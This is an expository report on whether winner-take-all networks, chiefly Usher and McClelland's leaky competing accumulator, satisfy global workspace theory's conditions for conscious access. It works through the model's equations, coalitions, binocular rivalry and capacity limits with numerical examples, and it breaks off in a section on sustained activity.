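# Whether winner-take-all competition can meet the conditions for access to a global workspace

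## What global workspace theory requires for access

Global workspace theory is an account of how conscious processes in the brain differ from unconscious ones. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988. Since 1998, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux and many colleagues have developed a version based on neurons and their connections. In both versions, the brain does most of its work unconsciously, in specialised processes that run in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it wins out over competing information and reaches a system that passes it on to the other processes.

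Winner-take-all competition is easy to build. Modellers have long had small networks whose units suppress one another until only one remains active. One example is Marius Usher and James McClelland's leaky competing accumulator, which began as a model of simple perceptual choices. Its units add up noisy input, lose activity through leak and inhibit one another. Whether such a network can meet global workspace theory's conditions for conscious access depends on how those conditions are stated, and workspace theorists have not always worded them the same way.

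### Access and experience

"Conscious" is used here in a narrow sense that relies on a distinction drawn by the philosopher Ned Block (1995). Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to see something or to be in pain. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples. A state is access-conscious if a representation of its content is ready to be used as a premise in reasoning, to guide action rationally and to guide speech. These three conditions are together sufficient, but Block does not require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states too.

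In Block's example, you are deep in conversation when, at noon, you realise that a pneumatic drill is digging up the street outside and has been for some time. Block says you experienced the noise all along, but you could not reason from it, complain about it or shut the window because of it until noon.

*Access and what it is like* (1995), a commentary published with Block's article, denies that the drill or his other cases show one kind of consciousness occurring without the other. Dehaene's lecture slides, *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux* (2026), classify a strong stimulus that gets no attention as "preconscious", a category that would presumably include the drill before noon. Dehaene acknowledges that Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme regard this category as a form of phenomenal consciousness without reportability. In *Conscious Processing and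 the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020) consider Lamme's related proposal that feedback within sensory cortex matters for experience and more global feedback for access. They call it untested because nobody has a method for producing experience without access.

Most of this report does not depend on settling this dispute, because the conditions it examines are conditions on access. Mashour and colleagues state that by "consciousness" they mean conscious access unless they specify otherwise. Block's definition is important for small networks, however, because it makes access relational. A content is access-conscious because of what the rest of the system is disposed to do with it, and Block adds that nothing going on inside a single module could make it so. Settling on a winner does not by itself give a network anything that reasons from the winner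 or acts on it.

### From Baars's workspace to a network of neurons

According to *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, Baars began with the puzzle of why the stream of consciousness is serial and very limited when the nervous system that produces it is mostly unconscious, works in parallel and has an enormous capacity. The term "global workspace" came from artificial intelligence, where it referred to a short-lived memory through which many specialised programs could cooperate on one problem.

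Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, give the theory in a form that already sounds like a competitive network. Specialised processes, none of them conscious by itself, join into coalitions. A conscious content arises when several streams of input settle on what they call a "winner-take-all equilibrium", and the result may set off a broadcast lasting some 100 to 200 milliseconds. They compare the broadcast to a fire alarm, which has to reach everybody because nobody can know beforehand which responders the fire will need. (The receivers also signal back to the source.)

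Baars suggested that the workspace lay in a diffuse activating system running from the brainstem to the thalamus. Mashour and colleagues object that this does not separate how awake a person is from what the person is conscious of. The neuronal version of the theory instead places the workspace in a particular network. In *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) divide the brain into two computational spaces. One consists of specialised processors with mostly local connections. The other, the global neuronal workspace, consists of neurons with long axons, scattered over many areas but especially dense in prefrontal and parietal cortex. These neurons allow processors for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention to exchange contents. The links to movement and language make a content reportable.

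Dehaene illustrates access with the fuel light in a car. A driver who notices it can then think about the next petrol station or mention it to a passenger. The car's electronics have also registered the low tank. But Dehaene says that in present machines, one program may hold information that the others don't use, and he would count that as unconscious processing in a brain.

The neuronal version of the theory uses several terms from the study of networks. One unit excites another if its activity raises the other's, and inhibits it if its activity lowers the other's. Recurrence means that connections run in loops, so a unit's activity returns to it through other units. According to Mashour and colleagues, these loops help conscious processing by amplifying weak signals and sustaining them. A stable state is a pattern of activity to which the network returns after a small disturbance, as a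 marble returns to the bottom of a bowl after a light tap. If a network has two stable states, a large enough disturbance can move it from one to the other, as a harder tap can send the marble into a neighboring bowl.

A winner-take-all network is a set of units that receive inputs and inhibit one another. The unit or group with the strongest support gradually silences the rest.

Winner-take-all competition and the workspace have similar mechanisms. In the 1998 proposal, the workspace's long axons are excitatory but may end on inhibitory neurons as well as excitatory ones, so an active group can suppress a distant rival by exciting the inhibitory cells near that rival. Dehaene and his co-authors also write in a review chapter that workspace neurons typically accumulate information through recurrent connections, roughly as the units of a leaky competing accumulator do.

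### The four access conditions

Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) come closest to an official list of conditions in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*. They recorded from electrodes inside the brains of ten patients with epilepsy while words flashed on a screen. They write that incoming visual information becomes conscious if and only if it meets three conditions. First, neurons in visual cortex must represent it explicitly by their firing. Second, this representation must reach a "minimal threshold of duration and intensity" to enter a further stage of processing, which involves parietal and prefrontal cortex in particular. Third, the resulting assembly of neurons, built up by both bottom-up signals and top-down attention, must ignite into a "self-sustained reverberant state" that involves many neurons throughout the brain.

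Gaillard and colleagues compared masked words, which they took to meet only the demand for explicit representation, with unmasked words, which they took to meet all three demands. Masked words appeared for 29 milliseconds between two other patterns, and unmasked words had no pattern after them. When the patients had to sort the words by emotional tone, their discrimination score was 0.02 for masked words, where zero is guessing, and 2.24 for unmasked ones. Yet masked words produced a measurable effect at 24.4 per cent of the 176 recording sites, against 68.8 per cent for unmasked words. These effects lasted 60 milliseconds on average for masked words and 378 for unmasked ones. So the brain can briefly register a word fairly widely without the patient having access to it. Gaillard and colleagues concede that the contrast does not isolate access, because a mask also degrades the visual signal,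 and some of the difference may therefore arise earlier in processing.

This list does not include the limit of one ignited assembly at a time. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux wrote in 1998 that "only one such 'workspace representation' can be active at any given time", and attributed this to wiring. The whole workspace is interconnected, whereas the specialised processors have local connections, which allow several representations to coexist. Mashour and colleagues include the limit in the definition of ignition, as the "sudden, coherent, and exclusive activation of a subset of workspace neurons", with the remaining workspace neurons inhibited.

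Apart from their claims about anatomy, these texts together yield four conditions, referred to below as the four access conditions, that can be tested in a network of any size.

1. A single active coalition: one set of units that excite one another is active, and inhibition keeps the others down.
2. Sustained activity: the coalition maintains itself through its own loops and does not depend on continued input.
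3. Ignition: activity passes from weak to strong in an abrupt jump that feeds on itself.
4. A threshold: an input that is too weak or too brief does not set off the jump.

The requirement for a single coalition is firmer in the neuronal version of the theory than in Baars's. Dehaene says in his slides that only one mental object can be conscious at a time and that any other has to wait. Baars and colleagues also describe a winner-take-all equilibrium, but they think a conscious moment may hold between one and four unrelated items. A network that leaves exactly one unit active therefore fits Dehaene's wording better than theirs.

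The texts broadly agree about sustained activity but differ on how long it lasts. In the 1998 paper, a representation that has invaded the workspace can stay active on its own and resist changes in the periphery until it is evaluated negatively or attention lapses, when another can replace it. In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, Dehaene and Naccache (2001) require activity to be amplified and to last long enough for several other processes to access it. They leave open whether a minimum duration is strictly necessary, though their model would lead them to expect at least about 100 milliseconds. The 2026 slides describe ignited activity as lasting for an arbitrary duration. A network that keeps its winner active for 100 milliseconds after the input stops would therefore meet the 2001 expectation but might not fit the 2026 description.

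Ignition has the broadest support. It appears in the 1998 paper (which calls the workspace's activity "all-or-none"), the 2009 list and the 2020 review. The 2020 definition already includes exclusivity, so a strict reader could treat the single coalition as part of ignition rather than a separate condition. Separating them is still useful in practice, because a network can reach one active unit through a smooth decline of the others, with no jump, and a lone unit that excites itself can jump without a rival to suppress.

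Gaillard and colleagues again state the threshold most plainly, although they apply it to the representation in visual cortex. Mashour and colleagues place it at a later stage, where a minimum of activity has to reach prefrontal cortex before ignition can occur there.

Removing the anatomy leaves out the explicit representation of a percept, the brain-wide scale of the ignited state, and broadcast, which is a separate requirement. Gaillard and colleagues ask why an ignited state should be a conscious one. They explain it by the massive connections of workspace neurons, which let an active assembly distribute its content to a great variety of other processors, rather than by the state's strength or duration.

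In global workspace theory, winning a competition does not amount to access. Dehaene and Changeux (2011), in *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing*, separate selection from access and cite evidence that a target can attract attention to its location while remaining invisible. The 1998 simulation of the Stroop task, in which a colour word appears in ink of a different colour, also separates the two. When the network has to name the word, the two possible answers compete, the word's answer becomes stronger, and lateral inhibition quickly extinguishes the other. This winner-take-all competition happens among the naming units without any need for the workspace, so according to the theory it is the kind of routine that can run unconsciously.

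### What it means to implement the theory

The claim that a network implements global workspace theory can mean that the network reproduces data on access, that it satisfies the conditions the theory states, or that satisfying those conditions is sufficient for conscious access, so the network has it. Much confusion comes from defending the first claim and then drawing conclusions that require the third.

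Most of the simulations in this literature are meant to account for experimental data. In the Stroop simulation, when the reward rule changes from naming the word to naming the ink, the network makes a run of errors, tries out patterns of workspace activity for about 30 trials, and settles on one that works. *A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data* (Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux, 2003) aims to connect what people report with physiological recordings. *Ongoing spontaneous activity controls access to consciousness* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2005) models inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task miss something obvious. In the model, an ignited state blocks the processing of outside stimuli. Dehaene and Changeux call their minimal network "highly simplified" and hope that it may clarify some of the phenomena.

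Fitting the data does not show that a network satisfies the conditions, because different mechanisms can produce the same data. Suppose that people report a faint stimulus either as clearly seen or as not seen at all. A network with two stable states would produce that pattern, but so would a network whose activity rises smoothly with the stimulus, if the modeller counts all activity above a threshold as "seen". Only the network with two stable states shows ignition, and one has to examine the dynamics to tell the two apart.

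Gaillard and colleagues wrote "if and only if", but this does not establish that the four access conditions are sufficient. They were describing visual information in a human brain, where an ignited assembly connects to language, memory and motor systems. The four conditions leave these systems out, so a network of a few units can meet all four without any other process to receive the winning signal. Such a network lacks the broadcast that Gaillard and colleagues use to explain why ignition matters. Restoring broadcast would bring the network closer to their theory, but it would still not prove sufficiency, because the theory might be wrong, or incomplete about what the receiving processes must be able to do. Block's definition, for example, requires reasoning and rational control, and a receiver that only copies a signal does neither.

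*Apophatic science*, a paper on what computational models can explain about consciousness, reads Dehaene as inferring that the Stroop model is conscious because it implements the theory. The evidence for that reading is thin. In the sentence the paper quotes, Dehaene calls conscious the representation that wins the competition for the workspace and is selected for global sharing. He does not say there that the simulation has conscious states, and in 1998 he and his co-authors had described it as "necessarily partial and incomplete". The inference is still tempting enough to be worth rebutting, whether or not Dehaene made it.

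A network with access might still have no experience. Block imagines a robot that is computationally identical to a person but whose silicon brain supports no phenomenal consciousness. He thinks such a robot is conceptually possible, though he grants that this is very controversial. Dehaene and Naccache would resist separating access from experience, since they postulate that the global availability of information is what we subjectively experience as a conscious state. Dehaene now says that consciousness is a computational property and that machines could therefore have it, but his requirements are demanding. For access alone, he wants a system that amplifies a selected piece of information and broadcasts it globally, so that information can be routed flexibly among all its modules.

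## How competition leaves a single active coalition

Mutual inhibition alone does not guarantee a single active coalition, the first condition for access. In the leaky competing accumulator, the strongest unit suppresses the other units completely at some settings but only partly at others, and the model's equations are simple enough to show which settings produce each result.

### The accumulator's equation

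Usher and McClelland introduced the model in *The time course of perceptual choice* (2001). Each alternative in a choice has one unit. The unit's activity, xᵢ, stands for the firing rate of a population of neurons and changes according to

τ dxᵢ/dt = Iᵢ − k xᵢ − β Σ xⱼ + noise, where xᵢ never falls below zero.

The left-hand side is a time constant, τ, multiplied by the rate of change of the unit's activity. Doubling τ makes everything happen half as fast.

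The input Iᵢ is the momentary evidence for alternative i. *Extending a biologically inspired model of choice* (Bogacz, Usher and colleagues, 2012) uses the example of a monkey that watches a cloud of dots, some drifting in one direction and the rest moving at random, and has to look in the direction of the drift. In this example, each unit's input is the firing of cells in visual cortex that respond to motion in that unit's direction.

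The leak term, −k xᵢ, reduces a unit's activity in proportion to that activity, so old evidence fades. Because a unit may also excite itself, k is the net leak rate, which is decay minus self-excitation. A unit without rivals settles at Iᵢ/k, where input and leak balance.

The term −β Σ xⱼ represents the competition. It subtracts β times the total activity of all the other units, so β measures how strongly each unit inhibits each of the others. The noise term is a random fluctuation, so the same stimulus can lead to different choices on different trials.

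Activity has a floor at zero because neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, but the floor is also essential to the competition. Without it, the activity of a strongly inhibited unit would fall below zero. The unit would then excite the others instead of inhibiting them, because negative activity multiplied by a negative weight is positive. Bogacz and colleagues simulated a choice among five alternatives, only two of which received input. Without the floor, the activity of the three units without input fell further and further below zero, which raised the activity of both units with input, including the one that was losing. With the floor, the three units stayed at zero and the losing unit's activity declined towards zero.

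Modellers implement the floor in two ways. *Action Planning and the Timescale of Evidence Accumulation* resets any negative value to zero at each step of the simulation. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* lets a unit's internal state fall below zero, like the voltage of a suppressed neuron, but the unit sends nothing to the others while its state is negative. According to Bogacz and colleagues, the two versions behave very similarly.

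### Two units

With two units, the outcome is easier to see if one follows the sum of their activities, s = x₁ + x₂, and the difference, d = x₁ − x₂. Leaving out the noise, and assuming that both units are above zero, adding the two units' equations gives

τ ds/dt = (I₁ + I₂) − (k + β) s

and subtracting the second from the first gives

τ dd/dt = (I₁ − I₂) + (β − k) d.

The sum always settles at (I₁ + I₂)/(k + β), but the difference settles, at (I₁ − I₂)/(k − β), only if k is larger than β. If β is larger than k, the last term is positive whenever unit 1 is ahead, so a lead reinforces itself. If unit 1 gains a little extra activity, leak reduces unit 1's activity at a rate of k times the gain, and inhibition reduces unit 2's at a rate of β times the gain. When the second reduction is larger, unit 1's lead widens.

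Suppose two units start at zero and receive inputs of 1 and 0.9, with k = 1 and β = 2. Both rise at first. After about three quarters of a time constant, unit 2 peaks at 0.23, while unit 1 has reached 0.34. Unit 2 then declines, reaching zero after about two time constants. Unit 1 is no longer inhibited and rises to I₁/k, which is 1, while unit 2 stays at zero.

With β = 0.5, the sum settles at 1.9/1.5, or about 1.27, and the difference at 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The units therefore end at about 0.73 and 0.53. Each partly suppresses the other, but both remain active for as long as the input lasts, so the competition produces no single winner.

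The floor makes the boundary between these outcomes depend partly on the inputs. When unit 1 is alone, its activity is I₁/k and it sends inhibition of βI₁/k to unit 2. This keeps unit 2 silent if it is at least as large as I₂, that is, if β/k is at least I₂/I₁. In the example this ratio is 0.9, so β = 0.95 would also leave unit 1 alone, even though β is smaller than k. And with β = 0.5, unit 1 would silence a rival whose input was 0.4. Inhibition stronger than the leak is thus sufficient for a single survivor, whatever the inputs, but weaker inhibition can silence a rival that is far enough behind. (An exact tie could persist in a network without noise. The slightest fluctuation would break it.)

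When inhibition is weak, a general rise in background input can make a network lose its single winner, even if the rise has nothing to do with the competing contents. The model in *Action Planning and the Timescale of Evidence Accumulation* gives both units the same constant input on top of the evidence, which controls how often they reach the floor. If β is 0.5 and the inputs are 1 and 0.4, only unit 1 stays active. Adding 1 to both inputs doesn't change the difference in evidence between the alternatives, but both units then stay active, at about 1.73 and 0.53.

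When β is 2, the unit with the weaker input can survive. If unit 2 is alone at 0.9, it sends unit 1 inhibition of 1.8, which is more than unit 1's input of 1. The state with unit 1 at 0 and unit 2 at 0.9 is therefore also stable, and the network reaches it if unit 2 starts with a lead of more than 0.1. In the simulations in *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, most trials end with the favoured unit active, but noise occasionally leaves the network in the opposite state. Both outcomes meet the access condition, which requires one active coalition but not that it be the best-supported one.

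The analysis extends to any number of units that inhibit one another equally. A third unit inhibits units 1 and 2 by the same amount, so its contribution cancels in the difference between their equations. The equation for the difference then holds for every pair, so when β exceeds k, no two units can stay active together in a stable state.

### Where the brain might lie in this range

Bogacz and colleagues show that, with two alternatives, the accumulator decides fastest for a given error rate when β equals k and both are large, so neither setting in the example is optimal. When β equals k, the difference between the units neither grows by itself nor decays, so it adds up the evidence for one alternative minus the evidence for the other, with early and late evidence counting equally. With β = 1, the example still ends with only unit 1 active, but after nine and a half time constants instead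 of two. A brain tuned for good decisions would therefore lie at the edge of the range in which competition always leaves one winner, and would decide somewhat more slowly or less accurately if it moved further into that range.

Psychologists can investigate whether inhibition or leak is stronger in people by varying when the evidence arrives. If inhibition is stronger, an early lead tends to persist, so early evidence should count for more. If the leak is stronger, early evidence decays, so late evidence should count for more. Bogacz and colleagues report that Usher and McClelland tried this and found large differences between individuals. Some relied more on early evidence, some on late evidence, and some weighted them equally. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* cites other experiments in which people had to respond promptly to a signal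 and early evidence mattered more, as expected if inhibition were stronger. But people may have stopped taking in evidence once they had enough, which would produce the same result without any inhibition.

How often people choose each alternative tells us even less. The same paper analyses a simplified accumulator that tracks only the difference between the two units, and finds that it can produce exactly the same choice probabilities whether leak or inhibition dominates. In the full model, both units may stay active when leak dominates, while only one does when inhibition dominates. So an accumulator can fit a person's choices perfectly without showing that the person's brain meets the first access condition.

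A model can respond while both of its units are still active, so a response alone doesn't show that competition has left a single winner. In one simulation by Bogacz and colleagues, with inputs of 4.41 and 3, a leak of 13 and inhibition of 7, the activity of the two units fluctuates around 0.30 and 0.07. The model responds when noise pushes one of them to the threshold of 0.4.

### Other rules for choosing a winner

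The accumulator is one of many procedures that modellers describe as winner-take-all or use for the same purpose. The simplest is a maximum operation, which finds the largest number in a list. *Robust parallel decision-making in neural circuits with nonlinear inhibition* (Kriener, Chaudhuri and Fiete, 2020) distinguishes two forms of it, one that returns the largest value and one that returns that value's position in the list. A winner-take-all network can provide both, because the identity of the active unit gives the position and its level of activity gives the value. With β = 2 and k = 1, for example, the accumulator's winner settles at exactly the level of its input.

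Softmax, a standard function in machine learning, converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises the constant e to the power of each number divided by a "temperature", then divides each result by the sum of the results. At a temperature of 1, inputs of 1 and 0.9 become 0.52 and 0.48. At 0.1, they become 0.73 and 0.27. Lowering the temperature further can bring the first share arbitrarily close to 1, but the second never reaches zero. Brains may do something related. *“Reliable organisms from unreliable components” revisited* describes networks in which inhibition acts by multiplication, so that each unit's activation is divided by the summed strength of its competitors, and cites a review suggesting that this kind of normalisation occurs throughout the brain. Normalisation makes the units compete for a limited total without eliminating any of them.

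Other networks let a fixed number of units win. This rule is usually called k-winners-take-all, where k is the number of winners, not the leak. The following table shows the result of each rule for inputs of 1 and 0.9.

| Rule | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Units left active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulator, β = 2, k = 1 | 1 | 0 | one |
| Accumulator, β = 0.5, k = 1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | two |
| Maximum, setting the rest to zero | 1 | 0 | one |
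| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | two |
| Division by the sum of the inputs | 0.53 | 0.47 | two |
| k-winners-take-all, two winners allowed | 1 | 0.9 | two |

The accumulator with β = 2 and the maximum operation give the same final answer, but only the accumulator reaches it through inhibition between active units. The first access condition requires this inhibition, so a program that sorts a list and deletes everything below the first entry would produce the same result without meeting the condition. The accumulator's outcome also depends on where its units start and can be wrong in the way described above, whereas a maximum operation has no starting state and always picks the larger input.

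Shoemaker (2015), in *Neuronal networks with NMDARs and lateral inhibition implement winner-takes-all*, analysed networks of neurons with NMDA receptors, whose ability to pass current depends on the neuron's voltage. As the inputs increase, such a network enters states in which one neuron is strongly active and the rest are weakly active or suppressed. In the accumulator, by contrast, multiplying all the inputs by ten would change every activity level but not the number of winners. *Mechanisms of competitive selection*, a review of such circuits, notes that some models pool the inhibition while others direct it at particular options, and that it is still unclear which of these details matter when there are more than a few options.

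The number of candidates matters a great deal to a workspace because it has to select from whatever the brain is processing at the time. Kriener and colleagues found that, with noise present, conventional winner-take-all networks fail to produce any winner when there are many units. The accumulator's equation shows the difficulty. Its floor stops noise from pushing a silent unit down, but noise can still push it up, so the losers are slightly active on average. If their average activity is 0.01 and β is 2, fifty losers send the leading unit inhibition of 1, which cancels its entire input in the example above.

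Kriener and colleagues solve the problem by adding a second threshold, below which a unit's activity does not contribute to the inhibition. Their modified network finds the strongest of N noisy inputs about N times faster than a procedure that examines them one by one, and it needs no retuning as N grows. They also point out that mutual inhibition between all pairs requires about N² connections, but only about N in a mathematically equivalent network with a shared pool of inhibitory neurons. The shared-pool network resembles the arrangement that Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux proposed for suppressing distant rivals in the workspace. A large workspace could therefore have a single winner, although the plain accumulator would not reliably produce one.

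### From a winning unit to a winning coalition

The workspace needs a winning coalition, but the accumulator's units all inhibit one another, so they cannot form one. Forming a coalition requires different connections, in which units excite others in their own group and inhibit only units in other groups.

Suppose there are two groups, A and B, with three units each. Every unit has a leak of 1, excites each of its two partners with strength 0.2 and inhibits each of its three opponents with strength 0.4. As long as all the units are above zero, the average activity of group A obeys

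τ dX_A/dt = (average input to A) − 0.6 X_A − 1.2 X_B.

This has the same form as the equation for a single accumulator unit. Excitation from its two partners reduces each unit's effective leak from 1 to 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, while inhibition from its three opponents adds up to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Since 1.2 exceeds 0.6, the difference between the groups grows. Two lone units with an inhibition of 0.4 and a leak of 1 would both have stayed active on similar inputs. Within a group, by contrast, subtracting one partner's equation from another's shows that the difference between them shrinks at a rate of 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, except for any part sustained by a difference in their inputs.

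Now the units of A receive inputs of 1, 0.8 and 0.3, and those of B receive 1.1, 0.4 and 0.3. B has the strongest single input, so one of its units would win a contest among individual units starting from zero. But A has more total input, and it wins if all six units start from zero. Its units settle at about 1.42, 1.25 and 0.83, and all three units of B fall silent. The third unit of A would have reached only 0.3 by itself, but its partners raise it to nearly three times that level, so the winning pattern includes a part with weak evidence.

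Roach, Churchland and Engel (2023) examined a more realistic version of this trade-off in *Choice selective inhibition drives stability and competition in decision circuits*. Earlier recordings had shown that inhibitory neurons are as selective for a particular choice as excitatory ones, so inhibition need not come from a nonselective pool. In their model, inhibition directed at the competing population allows a circuit to make decisions with weaker excitation within each population. This agrees with the equation for groups A and B, in which stronger inhibition between the groups would permit weaker excitation within them.

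In *Consciousness* (2005), Tiago Maia and Axel Cleeremans propose that coalitions compete in this way across much of the brain and that the winner determines what a person is conscious of at a given moment. The competition is "biased", a term from research on attention, because signals from higher areas favour some representations over others. They consider prefrontal cortex the most important source of these signals, since it can maintain a representation without input and despite distraction.

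One of the models they review shows how a bias decides a contest. In the task, people see a series of letters and have to press the left button when an X follows an A, and the right button for every other letter. When an A appears, the model presses right and also activates a prefrontal unit that stands for "left if X comes next". That unit stays active during the delay. When the X arrives, it excites two units in the layer that links stimuli to responses, one for each button. The left unit wins because it also receives support from the prefrontal unit, while the input from the X alone does not decide between them. The winning pattern spans two layers and consists of a memory and a response.

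In a model of visual attention that Maia and Cleeremans describe, prefrontal signals bias the competition towards one location or object, but a sufficiently conspicuous stimulus elsewhere can still win. In their account, a stimulus becomes conscious if its representation belongs to the winning coalition, and attention is a name for some of the influences on which coalition wins. They conclude that it is a mistake to ask whether attention comes before consciousness or the other way round.

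### Constraint satisfaction and the doubt about modules

Maia and Cleeremans regard the competition as a form of global constraint satisfaction, an idea from 1980s neural network research. Each connection in a network acts as a constraint. An excitatory connection favours states in which both units are active, and an inhibitory connection favours states in which only one is. When an input arrives, the units adjust to one another until the network reaches a stable state that fits the input and the connections reasonably well. Because the connections store what the network has learned, this state is in effect an interpretation of the input. The six-unit example is a small case of this, in which group A's third unit becomes active mainly because it fits with the other two.

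On this view, competition and agreement are parts of one process, and the coalition that forms the most coherent interpretation wins. Maia and Cleeremans suggest that conscious experience reflects a sequence of such stable states, which would explain why the stream of consciousness seems serial.

Maia and Cleeremans disagree with Dehaene and Baars about the specialised processors. They doubt that the brain contains strongly encapsulated modules, meaning processors that work without influence from other processes, because recurrent connections are abundant at every level of the cortex. They also cite the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes the syllable that a listener hears. If vision can alter hearing that much, the two systems do not first reach separate conclusions and then submit them to a workspace.

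The McGurk effect is weaker evidence than the anatomy, because a defender of modules could reply that there is a module for speech that receives information only from the eyes and ears. Maia and Cleeremans concede that the disagreement may be a matter of emphasis, since Dehaene and his colleagues describe workspace neurons as widely distributed.

The doubt still affects what exclusivity means. In the simulation of the Stroop task discussed earlier, a local contest between two naming units could end without involving the workspace. A network model by Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux similarly separates local processing from the workspace. It simulates the attentional blink, in which people often fail to report the second of two stimuli if it follows shortly after the first. In Maia and Cleeremans's description, each stimulus has its own pathway through four stages, and the pathways inhibit each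 other only at the last two. Coalitions representing both stimuli can therefore be active at the lower stages, while only one occupies the higher stages, which form the workspace.

If Maia and Cleeremans are right that the whole system settles together, local contests cannot be separated from the global one. A coalition would win by recruiting support across the brain, so winning would already involve much of the spread that workspace theory attributes to a later broadcast. A small accumulator would then be a less faithful model of access than it seems, because its units stand for finished alternatives and leave out the process by which the parts of the brain settle on one.

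They call the link between the winning coalition and experience a working hypothesis, and they acknowledge that a system with all the properties they describe might still have no experience.

### Binocular rivalry

In binocular rivalry, each eye is shown a different image, and people usually see the two images alternately, each for a few seconds. Maia and Cleeremans treat this as evidence that a single coalition wins. They also cite the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to point one way and then the other. People usually report one interpretation at a time, not a mixture. Block had suggested that losing coalitions might still contribute to experience. Maia and Cleeremans object that experience would then be full of stray lines and movements from those coalitions, but they concede that people might have such experiences and be unable to report them. Rivalry therefore supports the claim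 that only one coalition gains access more directly than the claim that only one contributes to experience.

The accumulator cannot easily explain the alternation. With β = 2 and inputs of 1 and 0.9, unit 1 settles at 1 and unit 2 at 0, and only a large fluctuation can move the network out of this state. Unit 2 can begin to rise only if unit 1 drops below 0.45, because above that level unit 1's inhibition exceeds unit 2's input. Many models of rivalry therefore assume that the dominant unit becomes fatigued, which would gradually lower its activity below 0.45.

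*Competition with and without priority control* (Marx, Gruenhage and colleagues, 2015) compared three winner-take-all models of rivalry. The first was a single circuit with two excitatory units, each exciting itself, and a shared inhibitory unit. The second added fatigue to the excitatory units. The third coupled two circuits, one representing the input and the other the percept. Each input unit excited the corresponding percept unit, but each percept unit fed back to the opposite input unit.

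They tested these models against three features of rivalry: the distribution of the periods for which one image dominates, the way these periods change with the strength of each image, and the effect of briefly removing both images. If the images disappear for more than about half a second, the one that was dominant before is more likely to return. A shorter gap favours the other. In the experiments, people viewed two striped patterns tilted 45 degrees in opposite directions, one in each eye. Marx and colleagues report that the coupled circuits reproduce all three features and fit the data better than competitive models without memory. (A single circuit forgets its winner when the input stops, whereas the coupled circuits can retain it.)

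The fit supports winner-take-all competition as an account of rivalry, but it less clearly supports strict exclusivity. Marx and colleagues count a percept as dominant when its unit is more than twice as active as the other. An accumulator with β = 0.8, k = 1 and inputs of 1 and 0.9 settles at 0.78 and 0.28, which meets their criterion even though the weaker unit is still active. They classify all other periods as transitions and exclude them from the analysis of both the model and the experiments. Any mixtures of the two images would occur in those periods.

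Such mixtures could still be consistent with the claim that one coalition wins. If each unit represents a whole image, a mixture means two units are active and the competition is unresolved. But if units represent small patches of the visual field, a mixture of the left half of one image and the right half of the other could be a single coalition, as long as the patches support one another. A model with one unit per image cannot distinguish these cases.

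Marx and colleagues' third model also fits poorly with the idea of a coalition as a set of mutually exciting units. The winning percept unit excites its rival's input unit, so the active units at the two levels do not simply reinforce each other, although the network as a whole can hold its current state. The percept units also remain active while the images are absent, and Marx and colleagues suggest that a later gate could keep this activity from reaching awareness. In their account, as in workspace theory, a unit can win the competition without its content becoming conscious.

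### Several items at once

Baars and colleagues claim that a conscious moment holds between one and four unrelated items, which challenges the idea of a single active coalition more seriously than rivalry does. Someone might be aware of both a colour and a musical note, which, unlike two rival images, are not incompatible interpretations of the same part of the world.

Baars and colleagues accept exclusivity for incompatible contents. They propose internal consistency as a property of consciousness and explain it by saying that mutually exclusive broadcasts degrade each other, with rivalry as their example. They explain the limit on unrelated items differently, as a possible biological trade-off for making contents available everywhere. In network terms, this suggests strong inhibition between incompatible items and weak inhibition between unrelated ones. The accumulator allows for both,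 since a pair with β = 2 leaves one unit active and a pair with β = 0.5 leaves two. A network with both kinds of connection could therefore resolve each conflict and still hold several items. Dehaene's neuronal workspace cannot combine the two kinds in this way because it is interconnected throughout.

Even strong, uniform inhibition can leave several winners if each unit's output is capped. Bogacz and colleagues describe versions of the accumulator in which a unit's output cannot exceed 1, because real neurons have a maximum firing rate. Take three units with inputs of 3.6, 3.5 and 3.4, with β = 2 and k = 1. The first two settle at 1.6 and 1.5, above the cap, so each sends an output of 1 and neither can suppress the other. Their combined inhibition of 4 exceeds the third unit's input and silences it. With inputs of around 5.5, three units would stay active and a fourth would not. The same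 equation that produces a single winner can thus also produce a small, fixed capacity, although in this version the capacity depends on the strength of the inputs.

Baars and colleagues are not consistent about whether a moment with four items contains four winners or one winner with four parts. Their winner-take-all equilibrium suggests one winner, as does their statement that each conscious event has a dominant source. But they also compare coalitions to radio channels competing for a narrow frequency band, which suggests that several could share the band. Calling the items "unrelated" does not settle the question, because two items with no direct connection could still belong to one coalition if the same prefrontal representation of a task supported both, as the memory for the letter A supports a particular response in the model above.

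The equations suggest a test, which is to suppress one of the four items and measure the effect on the others. If the items form one coalition, they excite one another, directly or through shared partners, so suppressing one should weaken the other three. If they are separate winners, they inhibit one another, so suppressing one should strengthen the rest or let a waiting item take its place. Either result would count against a model in which a single unit carries everything a person is conscious of at one time, such as an accumulator with one unit per item. Only the second result would count against a single coalition, and therefore against the first access condition as the neuronal version of the theory states it.

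## Activity that outlasts the stimulus

An accumulator can leave one unit active while a stimulus lasts, but the second access condition requires the winner to stay active without the stimulus. Suppose unit 1 has silenced unit 2 and both inputs then stop. All that remains of unit 1's equation is

τ dx₁/dt = −k x₁

so after a time t, unit 1's activity is its original level multiplied by exp(−kt/τ). If k = 1, it falls to 37 per cent of that level after one time constant and to less than 1 per cent after five. The inhibition strength β has dropped out of the equation, because unit 2 is silent and sends no inhibition. Stronger competition therefore does nothing to keep the winner going.

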